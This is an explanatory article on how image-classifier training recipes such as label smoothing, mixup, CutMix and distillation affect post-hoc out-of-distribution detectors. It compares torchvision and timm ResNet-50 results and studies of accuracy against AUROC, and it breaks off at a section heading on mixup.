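# How data augmentation, mixup and knowledge distillation change out-of-distribution detection

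## What a detector reads and what a training recipe contains

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the categories in a machine learning model's training data. Researchers study it mostly in image classification. A classifier with K classes turns an image into K numbers, one per class, and outputs the class with the largest number. It does this for any image, so a network with ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck will assign a photograph of an apple to one of the ten, possibly with high confidence. Where a wrong answer can cause harm, as in healthcare or driving, it makes sense to pair the classifier with a detector that flags such images before anyone acts on the label.

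Images of the K classes are in-distribution (ID), and images of anything else are OOD, whatever the picture quality. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark for this task, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for any classifier that has a dog class. Accuracy on blurred or redrawn pictures of known classes is a different problem, although it is often called OOD robustness or OOD generalization.

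Many detectors are post-hoc. They take a classifier that somebody has already trained and compute one number S(x) from what the network produces for an image x. With a threshold τ, the rule is to treat x as ID if S(x) ≥ τ and as OOD if S(x) < τ. (Zhang and colleagues write the rule the other way round, with high scores for OOD images, which only flips the sign.)

A post-hoc detector uses only the network it is given, so its quality depends on how that network was trained. Training has changed a lot over the past decade, and engineers now blend pairs of images, spread the label over several classes, and sometimes train one network to copy another's outputs, all to improve accuracy on the K classes. Whether these methods help or hurt detection is a separate question, and answering it requires specifying which part of the network the detector reads and exactly what changed in training.

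### Logits, features and five scores

Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the classifier as two steps. A large sub-network G first turns the image into a feature vector f = G(x) with D entries. A single linear layer then computes the logits, the raw class scores:

v = Wf + b

W is a matrix with one row per class, and b is a vector of K offsets. A class's logit is therefore large when the feature vector is long and points in the direction of that class's row in W. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_j = exp(v_j) / Σ_i exp(v_i). Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −Σ_j y_j log p_j, where the label y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

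Five detectors cover most of what follows.

| Detector | Score S(x), high for ID | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (maximum softmax probability) | max_j p_j | Logits, after the softmax |
| MLS (maximum logit score) | max_j v_j | The largest logit |
| Energy score | log Σ_j exp(v_j) | All logits |
| KNN score | −‖f − f_(k)‖ | Features, and the features of the training images |
| Mahalanobis distance | −min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ_c) | Features, and class statistics of the training images |

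The three logit scores are closely related. The energy score is a smoothed version of the largest logit and lies between MLS and MLS plus log K. MSP can be computed from the other two, because log MSP equals MLS minus the energy score. With three classes, for example, logits of (5, 1, 0) give an MSP of 0.976, an MLS of 5 and an energy score of about 5.02. Subtracting 3 from every logit gives (2, −2, −3), which leaves MSP at 0.976 but lowers MLS to 2 and the energy score to about 2.02. MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, while MLS and the energy score also depend on their overall level. That level may carry information about whether an image is familiar, but a change in training may also disturb it.

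The KNN score is computed from features, without the last layer. In its formula, f_(k) is the feature vector of the k-th nearest training image, so the score is high when at least k training images lie close by. (The small k counts neighbours and is unrelated to the number of classes K.) The Mahalanobis distance also uses features, but it summarises the training set instead of searching it. It models each class c as a Gaussian with mean μ_c, usually with one covariance matrix C for all classes, and measures how far f lies from the nearest Gaussian in units of that Gaussian's spread.

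The two feature scores can use information that is lost in the logits. In a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the feature vector has 2,048 entries, while a classifier for ImageNet, a widely used large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 logits. At least 1,048 independent directions in feature space therefore leave every logit unchanged. MSP, MLS and the energy score cannot detect an OOD image that differs from the training images only along those directions, but a detector that measures distances between features could in principle. Conversely, retraining W and b while leaving G unchanged changes all three logit scores but neither feature score.

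Some detectors combine the two sources. NNGuide (nearest neighbor guidance) multiplies an image's energy score by a guidance term. To compute that term, it takes the k nearest training images, multiplies each one's energy score by the cosine of the angle between its features and f, and averages the results. ASH, an activation-shaping method, modifies the feature vector and then computes logits from the result, so Xiong and colleagues count it among the logit-based scores.

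### AUROC and the false positive rate

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores above a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counted as half. On a scale of 0 to 100, chance is 50 and perfect separation is 100.

Suppose a detector gives four ID images the scores 9, 7, 6 and 5, and four OOD images the scores 8, 4, 3 and 2. That makes 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID image with score 9 scores higher than all four OOD images, and the other three ID images each score higher than every OOD image except the one with 8. The ID image has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is about 81%.

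AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but using a detector requires choosing one. The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) measures the errors at one threshold, and lower is better. With ID as the positive class, the threshold must let through at least 95% of ID images. There are only four here, so all of them must pass, which puts the threshold at 5. One of the four OOD images, with a score of 8, also passes, so FPR@95 is 25%.

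Zhang and colleagues take OOD as the positive class, which changes FPR@95 for the same eight scores to 75%. The detector now has to flag all four OOD images, so the threshold must rise above 8, and three of the four ID images fall below it. AUROC is the same under both conventions, which is one reason to prefer it for comparisons across papers. With thousands of images, the two versions of FPR@95 will usually differ less than in this toy case, but the threshold still depends on the lowest-scoring ID images when ID is the positive class and on the highest-scoring OOD images when OOD is.

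Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score or subtracting 3 from all of them changes neither. A training method that lowers all logits by the same amount therefore does not harm MLS as a detector. Training harms it only when some ID images fall below OOD images they previously scored above.

### The test images

For 1,000-class ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues use 45,000 images from the official validation set as ID test images and keep the other 5,000 for tuning detectors. They compare the ID test images with five collections of OOD images, divided into two groups.

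The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger parent collection, and NINCO has 5,879 images. Earlier OOD test sets for ImageNet included images that showed one of the 1,000 classes, so a detector that correctly scored such an image as ID was marked wrong. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein published NINCO in 2023 and checked its images by hand to keep ImageNet objects out for this reason.

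The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist (photographs of wild species), Textures (surface patterns) and OpenImage-O, a selection from the Open Images collection. For small datasets, Zhang and colleagues separate near from far by content. They found this unworkable for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes are so varied that no image is clearly far from all of them. Instead, they grouped the five collections by how difficult they were for existing detectors, with the harder ones in the near-OOD group. This grouping partly explains a low near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet, so comparing models on the same group is more informative than comparing the groups.

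Researchers who train many networks from scratch often use smaller datasets. ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of the ImageNet classes and the same five OOD collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny images in 10 and 100 classes. Each serves as near-OOD data for the other, together with Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD data are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), Textures and scenes (Places365). Xiong and colleagues often summarize a model's results as the mean of its near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC. On ImageNet, which has two near-OOD collections and three far-OOD ones, each near-OOD collection therefore counts more than each far-OOD one.

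### The ingredients of a recipe

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) expresses a model's accuracy as a function of its architecture, its training setting, and measurement noise. The training setting, or recipe, includes the optimizer, the learning rate schedule, the number of epochs (passes through the training data), the loss, the regularization, and any changes the engineer makes to images and labels before the network receives them. Xiong and colleagues divide these changes into augmentations that alter only the image and augmentations that also alter the label.

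Label smoothing alters nothing but the label. It replaces the one-hot label y by

y_smooth = (1 − β)y + βu

where u gives every class the probability 1/K. (Xiong and colleagues print u as a vector of ones, which would make the label sum to more than one, so 1/K must be the intended value.) With β = 0.1, the common choice, and 1,000 classes, the correct class gets 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001. The result is a soft label, a target that divides the probability among several classes. A network can no longer reduce its loss by making the correct logit ever larger, which is how smoothing limits overconfidence and why it matters to any detector that reads logits.

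Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x_mix = (1 − λ)x + λx₁ and y_mix = (1 − λ)y + λy₁

Mixing a cat image and a dog image with λ = 0.3 gives a double exposure with the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The training program draws each new λ at random from a Beta distribution, Beta(α, α), where α controls how evenly the images are typically blended. At α = 0.2, a common value for mixup, λ tends to be close to 0 or 1, and in about two thirds of draws one image makes up at least nine tenths of the blend. At α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At α = 10, most draws lie near one half, so most training images contain a substantial share of both originals.

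CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one image, pastes it over another, and divides the label according to the share of the area each image occupies. A patch that covers a fraction λ of the picture has sides √λ times as long as the picture's, so a patch covering a quarter of a 224 × 224 image is 112 × 112. Each pixel in the result comes from one real photograph, whereas mixup produces colours and outlines that no camera would record. CutMix usually uses α = 1, which on average mixes images much more evenly than mixup does at α = 0.2. Comparing the two methods at their default settings therefore also compares strong mixing with mild mixing.

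Recipes often use both mixup and CutMix, choosing one at random with equal probability. In the main text of *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong and colleagues call this combination "mixup", and only the supplement separates plain mixup from CutMix. Recipes can also add label smoothing. With β = 0.1, a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog then has a label of roughly 0.63 cat and 0.27 dog, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over all 1,000 classes.

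Image-only augmentation leaves the label as it was. Nearly every recipe crops a random part of the image, resizes it, and flips it left to right half the time. Stronger methods go further:

- TrivialAugment picks one operation at random, such as a change of brightness or a reduction in the number of colour levels, and applies it at a random strength.
- RandAugment applies several random operations in a row, at a strength that the engineer sets.
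- Random Erasing blanks out a region of the image with some probability, typically 10%.

Solarizing a photo of a dog or cutting a hole in it leaves the label "dog" at full probability, whereas mixup blends the labels of the two images it combines. Engineers use all of these methods to stop the network from memorising its training set.

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher network trained earlier, usually in addition to learning from the ordinary labels. The teacher's probabilities are also soft labels, but they depend on the image. Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same small probability for every photograph of a husky, whereas a teacher might assign 20% to "wolf" for a husky that looks like one, 2% for a typical husky, and almost nothing to "teapot" for either.

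A few other ingredients act on neither images nor labels. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. An exponential moving average (EMA) uses a running average of the weights as the final model. Stochastic depth skips random layers at each training step. Repeated augmentation puts several differently altered copies of the same image into one batch.

### What torchvision and timm use

Much of the research on OOD detection uses networks from torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch project. For many architectures, the library offers two sets of weights, v1 and v2. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation page says that v1 was trained with "a simple training recipe" and v2 with the library's new one. Requesting the default weights returns v2. Both sets are for the same ResNet-50 architecture, with the same number of parameters. The details of the two recipes come from PyTorch's *How to Train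 State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021).

The other common source is timm, a library that Ross Wightman started. He and his colleagues developed three main ResNet-50 recipes for it, A1, A2 and A3, which differ mainly in training length.

| Ingredient | torchvision v1 | torchvision v2 | timm A1 | timm A2 | timm A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 600 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
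| Optimizer | SGD | SGD | LAMB | LAMB | LAMB |
| Learning rate schedule | Steps | Cosine | Cosine | Cosine | Cosine |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
| Label smoothing β | None | 0.1 | 0.1 | None | None |
| Mixup α | None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CutMix α | None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Image-only augmentation beyond crops and flips | None | TrivialAugment, Random Erasing | RandAugment | RandAugment | RandAugment |
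| Repeated augmentation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stochastic depth | No | No | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |
| EMA of weights | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training image size | 224 | 176 | 224 | 224 | 160 |
| Distillation | No | No | No | No | No |

The v2 recipe also raises the batch size from 256 to 1,024, lowers the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.00002, and exempts the normalization layers from weight decay. In all, about a dozen things change between v1 and v2. A difference in detection between the two sets of weights therefore shows that something in the recipe matters, but not which change is responsible. To isolate the effect of one change, a researcher needs pairs of networks that have the same architecture and differ in only one ingredient of the recipe.

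Xiong and colleagues trained such networks on ImageNet-200 and the CIFAR datasets, keeping the names v1 and v2 for shorter versions of the recipes. Their v1 networks train for 100 epochs on a cosine schedule instead of 90 epochs with a step schedule. Their full v2 trains for 200 epochs, and a variant called v2* trains for 100. The augmentation settings are those of the original v2.

The label v1 does not stand for one recipe across architectures either. PyTorch's *Image classification reference training scripts* list the command for each network, and the simple recipes vary:

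- ResNeXt trains for 100 epochs.
- MobileNetV2 trains for 300 epochs, with a lower initial learning rate that shrinks by 2% every epoch instead of dropping to a tenth every 30 epochs.
- RegNet uses a cosine schedule with a warm-up phase.
- MobileNetV3 trains for 600 epochs with AutoAugment and Random Erasing, though without any change to the labels.

The scripts contain no simple recipe for vision transformers. ViT-B/16 trains with label smoothing of 0.11, mixup at α = 0.2 and CutMix at α = 1.0. Swin trains with label smoothing of 0.1, much stronger mixup at α = 0.8, and CutMix at α = 1.0. Xiong and colleagues therefore list their ViT and Swin models as v2, with no v1 counterpart. A v1 ResNet and a torchvision ViT differ in how their training data is labelled as well as in architecture.

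The timm recipes use binary cross-entropy, whereas torchvision v2 uses softmax cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy treats classification as K separate yes-or-no problems. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, Wightman and colleagues set the target to 1 for both classes (or slightly less with label smoothing), reasoning that a person could probably recognise both. The mixing weight λ then affects the image but not the label. The change of loss also affects the logits. Softmax cross-entropy stays the same when every logit rises by the same constant, so it alone does not constrain their overall level. Binary cross-entropy does, because it passes each logit through its own sigmoid function. MLS and the energy score both depend on that level, so a finding about mixup in torchvision networks may not carry over unchanged to timm networks.

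The appendix to *ResNet strikes back* adds four alternative recipes, B, C.1, C.2 and D, with other optimizers and 600 to 800 epochs. All four use label smoothing of 0.1 and Random Erasing, and all but D return to ordinary cross-entropy. All seven recipes in the paper use Mixup, and all but B use CutMix, so the paper offers no modern ResNet-50 recipe without mixed images for comparison.

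## Whether a more accurate classifier is a better detector

Torchvision's v2 recipe raises the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.18% to 80.92%. But when Xiong and colleagues used the two sets of weights for detection, the AUROC of MLS fell from 83.02 with v1 to 72.84 with v2, a drop of about 10 points, or 12% in relative terms. They note that most post-hoc detectors offer improvements smaller than this drop.

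The loss varies a great deal between detectors:

| Detector | AUROC with v1 | AUROC with v2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 83.02 | 72.84 | −10.18 |
| ASH | 83.97 | 53.53 | −30.44 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | −20.91 |
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | −0.73 |

ASH is slightly better than MLS on v1 and close to useless on v2. KNN, which doesn't use the logits, hardly changes. None of the four improves with the extra 4.7 points of accuracy. This is surprising, because earlier comparisons had found that more accurate classifiers were better at detection.

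### The evidence in favour of accuracy

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting images from new classes. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying images from known classes while flagging images from new ones, so it amounts to OOD detection combined with ordinary classification. The result wasn't obvious in advance, because a network that fits its K classes very closely might keep only the features that tell those classes apart, and so be poor at noticing anything else.

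They began with small datasets and a lightweight network. For each dataset they trained on some of the classes and held out the rest as OOD. For example, they trained on six of the ten digits in MNIST and on 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. They used MSP and two versions of ARPL, a more elaborate method that learns points in feature space representing what each class is not. AUROC and accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that all the results lie on a rising straight line.

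That correlation pools results from different datasets, which makes it less impressive than it looks. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from digits left out of training, while Tiny ImageNet is hard on both counts. Differences like these could produce much of the correlation even if accuracy made little difference on any one dataset.

Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment avoids this problem, since every model in it classifies the same 1,000 classes. They tested pretrained timm weights for several families of network on two sets of 1,000 other ImageNet-21K categories. Categories in the "Hard" set are close in meaning to the training classes, and those in the "Easy" set are more distant. The SSB-hard images in current benchmarks come from this work. The correlation was 0.88 on Hard and 0.63 on Easy. Among ResNets alone it was 0.99 on Hard and 1.00 on Easy.

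A near-perfect linear relationship between accuracy and detection is strong evidence, but what it shows depends on how the models differ. ResNets usually differ in depth. If they were all trained with the same recipe, the relationship shows how detection changes as a network grows, but not how it changes when the same network is trained with a different recipe.

Vaze and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the correlation, based on calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

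P(ŷ = y | f(x) = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

where ŷ is the predicted class, y is the correct one and f(x) is the probability that the classifier outputs. Among images that it labels with 70% confidence, for instance, it should get 70% right. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that with infinite data the classifier that minimises it is perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that a lower test error brings a real network closer to that minimum. A more accurate network should then be better calibrated, and low confidence should be a better sign that something is wrong with the prediction, including that the image belongs to no known class.

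The argument has two gaps. First, calibration is defined on ID images, so it doesn't constrain a network's confidence on OOD images. Second, the step from accuracy to calibration depends on the training labels. With label smoothing, a network minimises its loss on an unmistakable photograph of a dog by giving "dog" a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1, and mixup moves the target further from 1. A training recipe can therefore raise accuracy while moving the network away from the calibrated optimum.

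Vaze and colleagues nevertheless applied their finding successfully. They improved the accuracy of the MSP baseline with longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing, and replaced MSP with MLS. This simple detector beat the best published results on four of the six standard open-set benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues, however, name label smoothing as one of the causes of v2's poor detection. The two results are compatible, because the overall gain doesn't show what label smoothing contributed. Longer training and stronger augmentation may have improved detection more than label smoothing harmed it.

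### A separate test for each of 525 classifiers

The broadest evidence that a more accurate classifier is a better detector comes from *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), which compares 525 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from torchvision and timm, mostly with MSP as the detector.

They were wary of using one fixed set of OOD images for all of them. An earlier test set, ImageNet-O, consists of images that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 with MSP failed on them. All of the other models duly do better on ImageNet-O than ResNet-50, which mostly reflects how its creators chose the images. Galil and colleagues instead construct a separate test for each classifier, in five steps:

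1. They start from ImageNet-21K and remove every class that overlaps with the 1,000 training classes. "Bear" goes because "brown bear" is a training class, and "pool table" goes because pictures of pool balls tend to show one. From each class that remains they take 200 images, 150 for estimating difficulty and 50 for testing.
2. They run the classifier on the 150 estimation images of each OOD class and average its confidence. This average is the severity score of the class. A high score means that the classifier is confident about images it should flag, so the class is hard to detect.
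3. They sort the OOD classes from the lowest severity score to the highest.
4. They slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, one class at a time. Each position of the window gives a group of 1,000 classes of similar difficulty.
5. They pick eleven of these groups, from the easiest (level 0) through the median (level 5) to the hardest (level 10), and compute an AUROC for each with the 50 test images per class and the ImageNet validation set.

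In symbols, the severity score of an OOD class ȳ for a classifier f and a confidence score κ is

s(ȳ | f, κ) = (1/n) Σ κ(x | f)

where the sum runs over the n = 150 estimation images of the class. As a small example, take five OOD classes with severity scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and a window of two classes. The window has four positions, and the groups run from the easy pair (0.2, 0.3) to the hard pair (0.6, 0.9).

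Most OOD classes fall at each difficulty level for at least one model, so how hard a class is depends heavily on the classifier. A few classes are hard for nearly all models. For example, every model labelled more than half of the viceroy butterfly photographs as monarchs, an ImageNet class that viceroys closely resemble.

Under this design, two classifiers with the same AUROC at level 5 have usually been tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair at level 10. Suppose classifier A has a higher AUROC on its own hardest group than classifier B has on B's. No group is harder for A than its own, so A would do at least as well on B's group, and therefore better than B on the same images. This argument is nearly right, but the severity score is an average, whereas AUROC depends on the order of the scores, so the group with the highest average confidence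 may not be exactly the one with the lowest AUROC. The reverse argument works for level 0, but neither argument works for the nine levels in between.

Accuracy was the best predictor of detection among the properties examined. The Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the models, was 0.65 between accuracy and AUROC averaged over the levels. It was between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8 and weaker at the two hardest levels, where all models approach chance.

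Among the most accurate fifth of the models, however, the correlation dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43. Some drop is expected in any group of models with similar accuracy, because other differences between them then matter more. But in the same group, detection correlated more strongly with how well a model's confidence separates its correct predictions from its wrong ones on ID images. That correlation rose from 0.4–0.5 in the full collection to 0.54–0.77 among the most accurate fifth. This measure is more useful than accuracy for choosing between two strong classifiers to use with MSP.

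The 525 models also differ in architecture, size, training data and recipe at once. Galil and colleagues compared matched pairs for a few training methods, and knowledge distillation did best at most difficulty levels, but they calculated the accuracy correlation across the whole mixed collection. A positive correlation in such a collection can hide harm from individual recipes. Suppose that larger networks are much better at both classification and detection, and that a recipe like v2 slightly raises accuracy and slightly lowers AUROC at every size. The overall correlation would be positive, although the new recipe made detection worse at every size.

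### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, removed architecture from the comparison. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all with ImageNet as the training set:

- one baseline with the original simple recipe
- 15 networks from adversarial training, in which the training program alters each image slightly so as to cause an error, up to a limit ε, and the network has to classify it correctly anyway
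- 22 with various augmentations, including mixup and CutMix
- 7 that first learned features by contrastive or self-supervised methods
- 10 with modern recipes, namely torchvision v2 and nine sets of timm weights
- one with frozen random filters

Krumpl and colleagues tested each network with 21 detectors on eight OOD test sets. Five are the near-OOD and far-OOD collections that Zhang and colleagues use for ImageNet. The other three are MNIST's handwritten digits, a similar set of small clothing images, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure. Krumpl and colleagues retuned any adjustable detector settings for each network, so a poor result on a modern recipe isn't merely due to settings chosen for the old one.

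Among networks no more accurate than the baseline (76.19%), AUROC tends to rise with accuracy (Spearman correlation 0.38). Among more accurate networks it tends to fall slightly (−0.082), and across all the networks the correlation is 0.04. The same pattern appears on all four kinds of test set, and with FPR@95 as well as AUROC.

Neither half of this pattern is clear evidence about the effect of accuracy. Much of the rise comes from adversarially trained networks, which make up 15 of the 29 networks below the baseline and include most of the least accurate ones. Such a network has an accuracy of 75.90% and a mean AUROC of 88.90 with ε = 0 (no alteration), but 62.86% and 79.85 with ε = 3 on one of the two scales that Krumpl and colleagues use. Strong adversarial training lowers both accuracy and AUROC, but it also narrows the gaps between logits, so the fall in AUROC need not come from the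 fall in accuracy.

The published rank correlation for the decline above the baseline is only −0.082, which means that accuracy rank accounts for less than 1% of the variation in AUROC rank. This coefficient seems to describe individual results rather than whole networks, because Krumpl and colleagues give p-values far below 0.001 even for the overall correlation of 0.04. Such p-values would be impossible with 56 data points but are about right for 9,408, the number of combinations of network, detector and test set. In data like these, differences between detectors and between test sets are much larger than differences between networks.

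Averaging the results for each network first gives a clearer decline. For the 26 networks that are more accurate than the baseline, the rank correlation between accuracy and the mean AUROCs that Krumpl and colleagues list is about −0.5. (This is a calculation from their table and not a figure they report.) So there is a real tendency for the most accurate ResNet-50s to be worse detectors on average. It is still a poor guide to any particular network, as a few of the 56 show:

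| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized images only | 60.22 | 6.80 | 84.65 |
| timm A3 | 77.45 | 6.60 | 79.07 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 2.74 | 89.54 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 |
| timm D | 79.95 | 2.97 | 83.47 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 8.71 | 84.65 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 43.78 | 75.69 |
| torchvision v2 | 80.92 | 41.27 | 74.33 |

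The A3, AutoAugment and mixup networks have accuracies within 0.1 points of one another, but their mean AUROCs span more than 10 points. A1 and its variant A1h are equally accurate, but their mean AUROCs differ by 9 points. A network trained only on images that look like paintings classifies 60% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80% for A1, yet the two are equally good detectors on average.

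Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, also bears on the theoretical argument for accuracy. Torchvision v2 is more accurate than the baseline, but its calibration error is 41.27%, against the baseline's 3.62%. If all of v2's calibration error is underconfidence, as its soft labels would suggest, its average confidence is only about 40% although it is right 81% of the time. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection either, since timm D has almost the lowest calibration error in the table but a lower mean AUROC than the badly calibrated mixup network.

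Averaging over 21 detectors hides large differences between them. Below the baseline, AUROC rises steeply with accuracy for MSP but only modestly for KNN. Above the baseline, AUROC declines markedly for ReAct and SCALE, which modify the feature activations before computing a score. It barely declines for GRAM, which uses statistics of activations from many layers, and doesn't decline for KLM, which uses the softmax probabilities. Krumpl and colleagues also found that the particular pairing of network and detector accounts for about 21% of the variance in AUROC, more than either the network or the detector alone.

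According to Krumpl and colleagues, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) had earlier reported that accuracy and open-set performance correlate negatively on large-scale benchmarks. Two of its three authors had also worked on the 2021 paper that argued that more accurate classifiers are better detectors. Krumpl and colleagues think Wang and colleagues got this result because they examined a narrow set of models, in the context of training with auxiliary OOD images, and missed that performance rises with accuracy at lower accuracies.

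### Whether detectors only find misclassified images

A more accurate classifier could be a better detector because it misclassifies fewer ID images. Networks tend to be less confident about ID images that they misclassify, so a detector may mistake these images for OOD. If accuracy affected detection only in this way, detectors would be recognising misclassified images rather than unfamiliar ones, a possibility that earlier work on noisy training labels had raised.

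Krumpl and colleagues tested this by splitting the ID test images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then computing a separate AUROC for each group against the OOD images. They also measured how well each detector separates the two ID groups. The figures summarise all 56 networks.

| Detector | Correct ID against incorrect ID | Correct ID against OOD | Incorrect ID against OOD |
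|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

A detector that only found errors would score about 50 in the last column, because the network is also wrong about every OOD image. MSP scores 67.70, so it detects something beyond errors, but its score drops by 23 points when the ID images are misclassified. KNN's score drops by only 5. GRAM separates correct from incorrect predictions no better than chance, and it detects OOD images equally well whether or not the ID images are classified correctly. Good detection is therefore possible without any sensitivity to errors.

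These figures also make it possible to estimate how much accuracy contributes directly. AUROC is an average over ID images, so for a network with accuracy a,

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct ID) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect ID)

If both AUROCs on the right stay fixed, each additional point of accuracy raises MSP's overall AUROC by about 0.23 points, KNN's by 0.05 and GRAM's by practically nothing. Across networks with accuracies from 60% to 85%, this effect alone would raise MSP's AUROC by nearly 6 points. This may partly explain why Galil and colleagues, who relied mainly on MSP, found such a consistent correlation. The step from v1 to v2, however, would raise MSP's AUROC by only about 1 point, which is small compared with the 10 points that Xiong and colleagues saw MLS lose.

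Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall for correctly classified images alone and for incorrectly classified images alone, so misclassified images don't explain the decline above the baseline either. In networks trained with mixup or CutMix, unlike the others, every detector separates OOD images about equally well from correctly and incorrectly classified ID images, so correcting errors brings almost no direct gain in detection.

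### What accuracy can predict

Accuracy is most useful for comparing networks of different sizes trained with the same recipe, as members of the ResNet family often are, and for predicting how well MSP performs across a wide range of classifiers. Very low accuracy also suggests poor detection when it results from strong adversarial training, but the network trained on stylized images shows that not every inaccurate network is a poor detector.

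When two training recipes are applied to the same architecture, the more accurate network isn't reliably the better detector. Replacing v1 weights with v2 weights improves accuracy on every standard test, but makes MLS much worse and barely changes KNN. An engineer would discover this only by measuring detection separately, with the detector actually in use. The drop in MLS doesn't show that higher accuracy harms detection, since the AutoAugment network is more accurate than the baseline and has one of the highest mean AUROCs of the 56. Xiong and colleagues trace most of the damage in v2 to two of its ingredients, label smoothing and mixup.

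## How label smoothing and mixup lower the largest logit

Label smoothing and mixup both train the network on soft labels, and a soft label limits how far the correct logit should rise above the others. A one-hot label sets no such limit. Suppose that a classifier gives every wrong class the same logit and that the correct logit is larger by a gap g. With a one-hot label, the cross-entropy loss is

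log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−g))

which keeps falling as g grows and never quite reaches zero. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, proposed label smoothing as a remedy, because they thought that a network that keeps widening this gap becomes too confident and less able to adapt.

Smoothing of strength β adds a cost in proportion to the gap:

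log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−g)) + β(1 − 1/K)g

Once the network is nearly certain, the first term can hardly fall any further, while the second keeps rising. The loss is lowest where the softmax probabilities equal the targets. With β = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others, so the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1.

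| Gap g | Loss with a one-hot label | Loss with label smoothing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.05 | 2.54 |
| 9.1 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 0.0003 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 2.00 |

If the wrong logits differ from one another, the added cost is β times the difference between the correct logit and the average of all K logits. For two classes, *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) splits the same loss differently, into a slightly reduced cross-entropy and a penalty:

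(1 − 2ε) log(1 + e^(−t)) + ε log(2 + 2 cosh t)

Here ε is the target for the wrong class, and t is the correct logit minus the wrong one, so t is negative when the network misclassifies the image. The penalty is smallest at t = 0 and grows roughly linearly with |t|, so it discourages large logit gaps whether or not the prediction is right. With ε = 0.05, the total loss is lowest at t = ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

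Trained networks behave much as this calculation predicts. According to *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), smoothing encourages the correct logit to exceed every wrong one by the same amount, which depends on the smoothing strength. With one-hot labels, the correct logit is typically far above the rest, and the wrong logits can differ widely. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) gives an extreme example in which a CIFAR-10 network trained with smoothing of 0.75 has logits spanning a range of about 1.2 on test images, compared with 20 without smoothing. For ten classes and this smoothing strength, the calculation gives a best gap of 1.5, or 1.1 if the smoothed probability is shared only among the nine wrong classes.

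Softmax cross-entropy constrains only the gaps between logits, but in practice the gap also largely determines the largest logit, which MLS depends on. The gradient of the loss with respect to logit j is p_j − y_j. The probabilities and the targets each sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Ordinary gradient descent on the last layer therefore leaves the sum of the rows of W unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. The average logit stays small, so a gap of 9.1 goes with a largest logit of roughly 9.1.

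### The limit that mixup sets

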